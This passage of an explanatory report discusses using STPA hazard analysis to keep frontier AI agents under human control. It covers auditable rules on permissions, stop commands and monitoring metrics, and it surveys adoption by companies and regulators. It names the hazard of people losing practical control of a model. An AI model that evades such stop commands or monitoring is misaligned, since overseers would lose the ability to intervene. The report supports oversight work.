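The rules from the 2026 study are more specific than "keep the model under control", but most still lack something an auditor would need:

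| Rule | Records to inspect | What the company must still define |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer must remove permissions that the task does not require | Permission logs | What each task requires |
| The oversight team must stop the agent in time | Times of alerts and stop commands | The time limit and the event that starts it |
| Safeguards must match the model's capabilities | Test results for each version | A way to compare capabilities with safeguards |

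To detect gradual weakening, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report measures such as the share of activity they monitor, the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. They propose publishing summaries and giving a designated auditor full access, because publishing all the details could help attackers. They do not rank the hazards, because they lack the data to estimate likelihood or severity.

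A company can have a named officer, a written rule and a stop button and still be unable to act in time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), on accountability in frontier AI, warns that "formal authority may remain while practical control disappears" when systems change faster than people can respond. It therefore calls for observable evidence that people exercise their authority. For the rule on stopping an agent, this evidence could include the times of real interventions and the results of drills.

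An auditor would also need to check the quality of the STPA itself. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The audit used the SAE standard J3307, which appeared only in March 2025. The project scored zero on 57 of 70 items. Its engineers were talented and used STPA's terminology, but they had no formal training in the method and no experienced facilitator. An auditor would therefore learn little from an AI company's statement that it "uses STPA" without seeing the supporting documents.

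### Who has adopted the method?

As of late 2026, no frontier AI company appears to have published an STPA of how it deploys its own models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used the method to check a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius reported that the companies' safety frameworks at the time mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way to identify hazards.

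Google is the closest example of a frontier AI deployer using STPA, but it uses the method for a different purpose. The engineers who keep its services running write in their USENIX article that they have adopted STAMP and used STPA to find hundreds of scenarios that could cause problems, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. On its own website, Google says more cautiously that it is "exploring" STAMP. Neither account covers the risk that people lose control of a frontier model, and the safety supervisor that Negri proposes for Amazon's robots doesn't address that risk either.

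Thomas and Young report that government bodies, large organisations and supply chains have begun to require STPA, but they mention no such requirement for frontier AI. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has a webcast that teaches the method for systems that include AI (SEI, 2026), which shows interest but creates no obligation. J3307 applies to every industry, so an AI company could use it now, but Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI that would call for this.

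A company could use STPA for the risk assessments described in SB 53 and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but neither appears to require the method. SB 53 makes companies assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the riskiest models and not to AI systems, but it says that their risk assessments should, where reasonably foreseeable, include the architecture and other software around a model.
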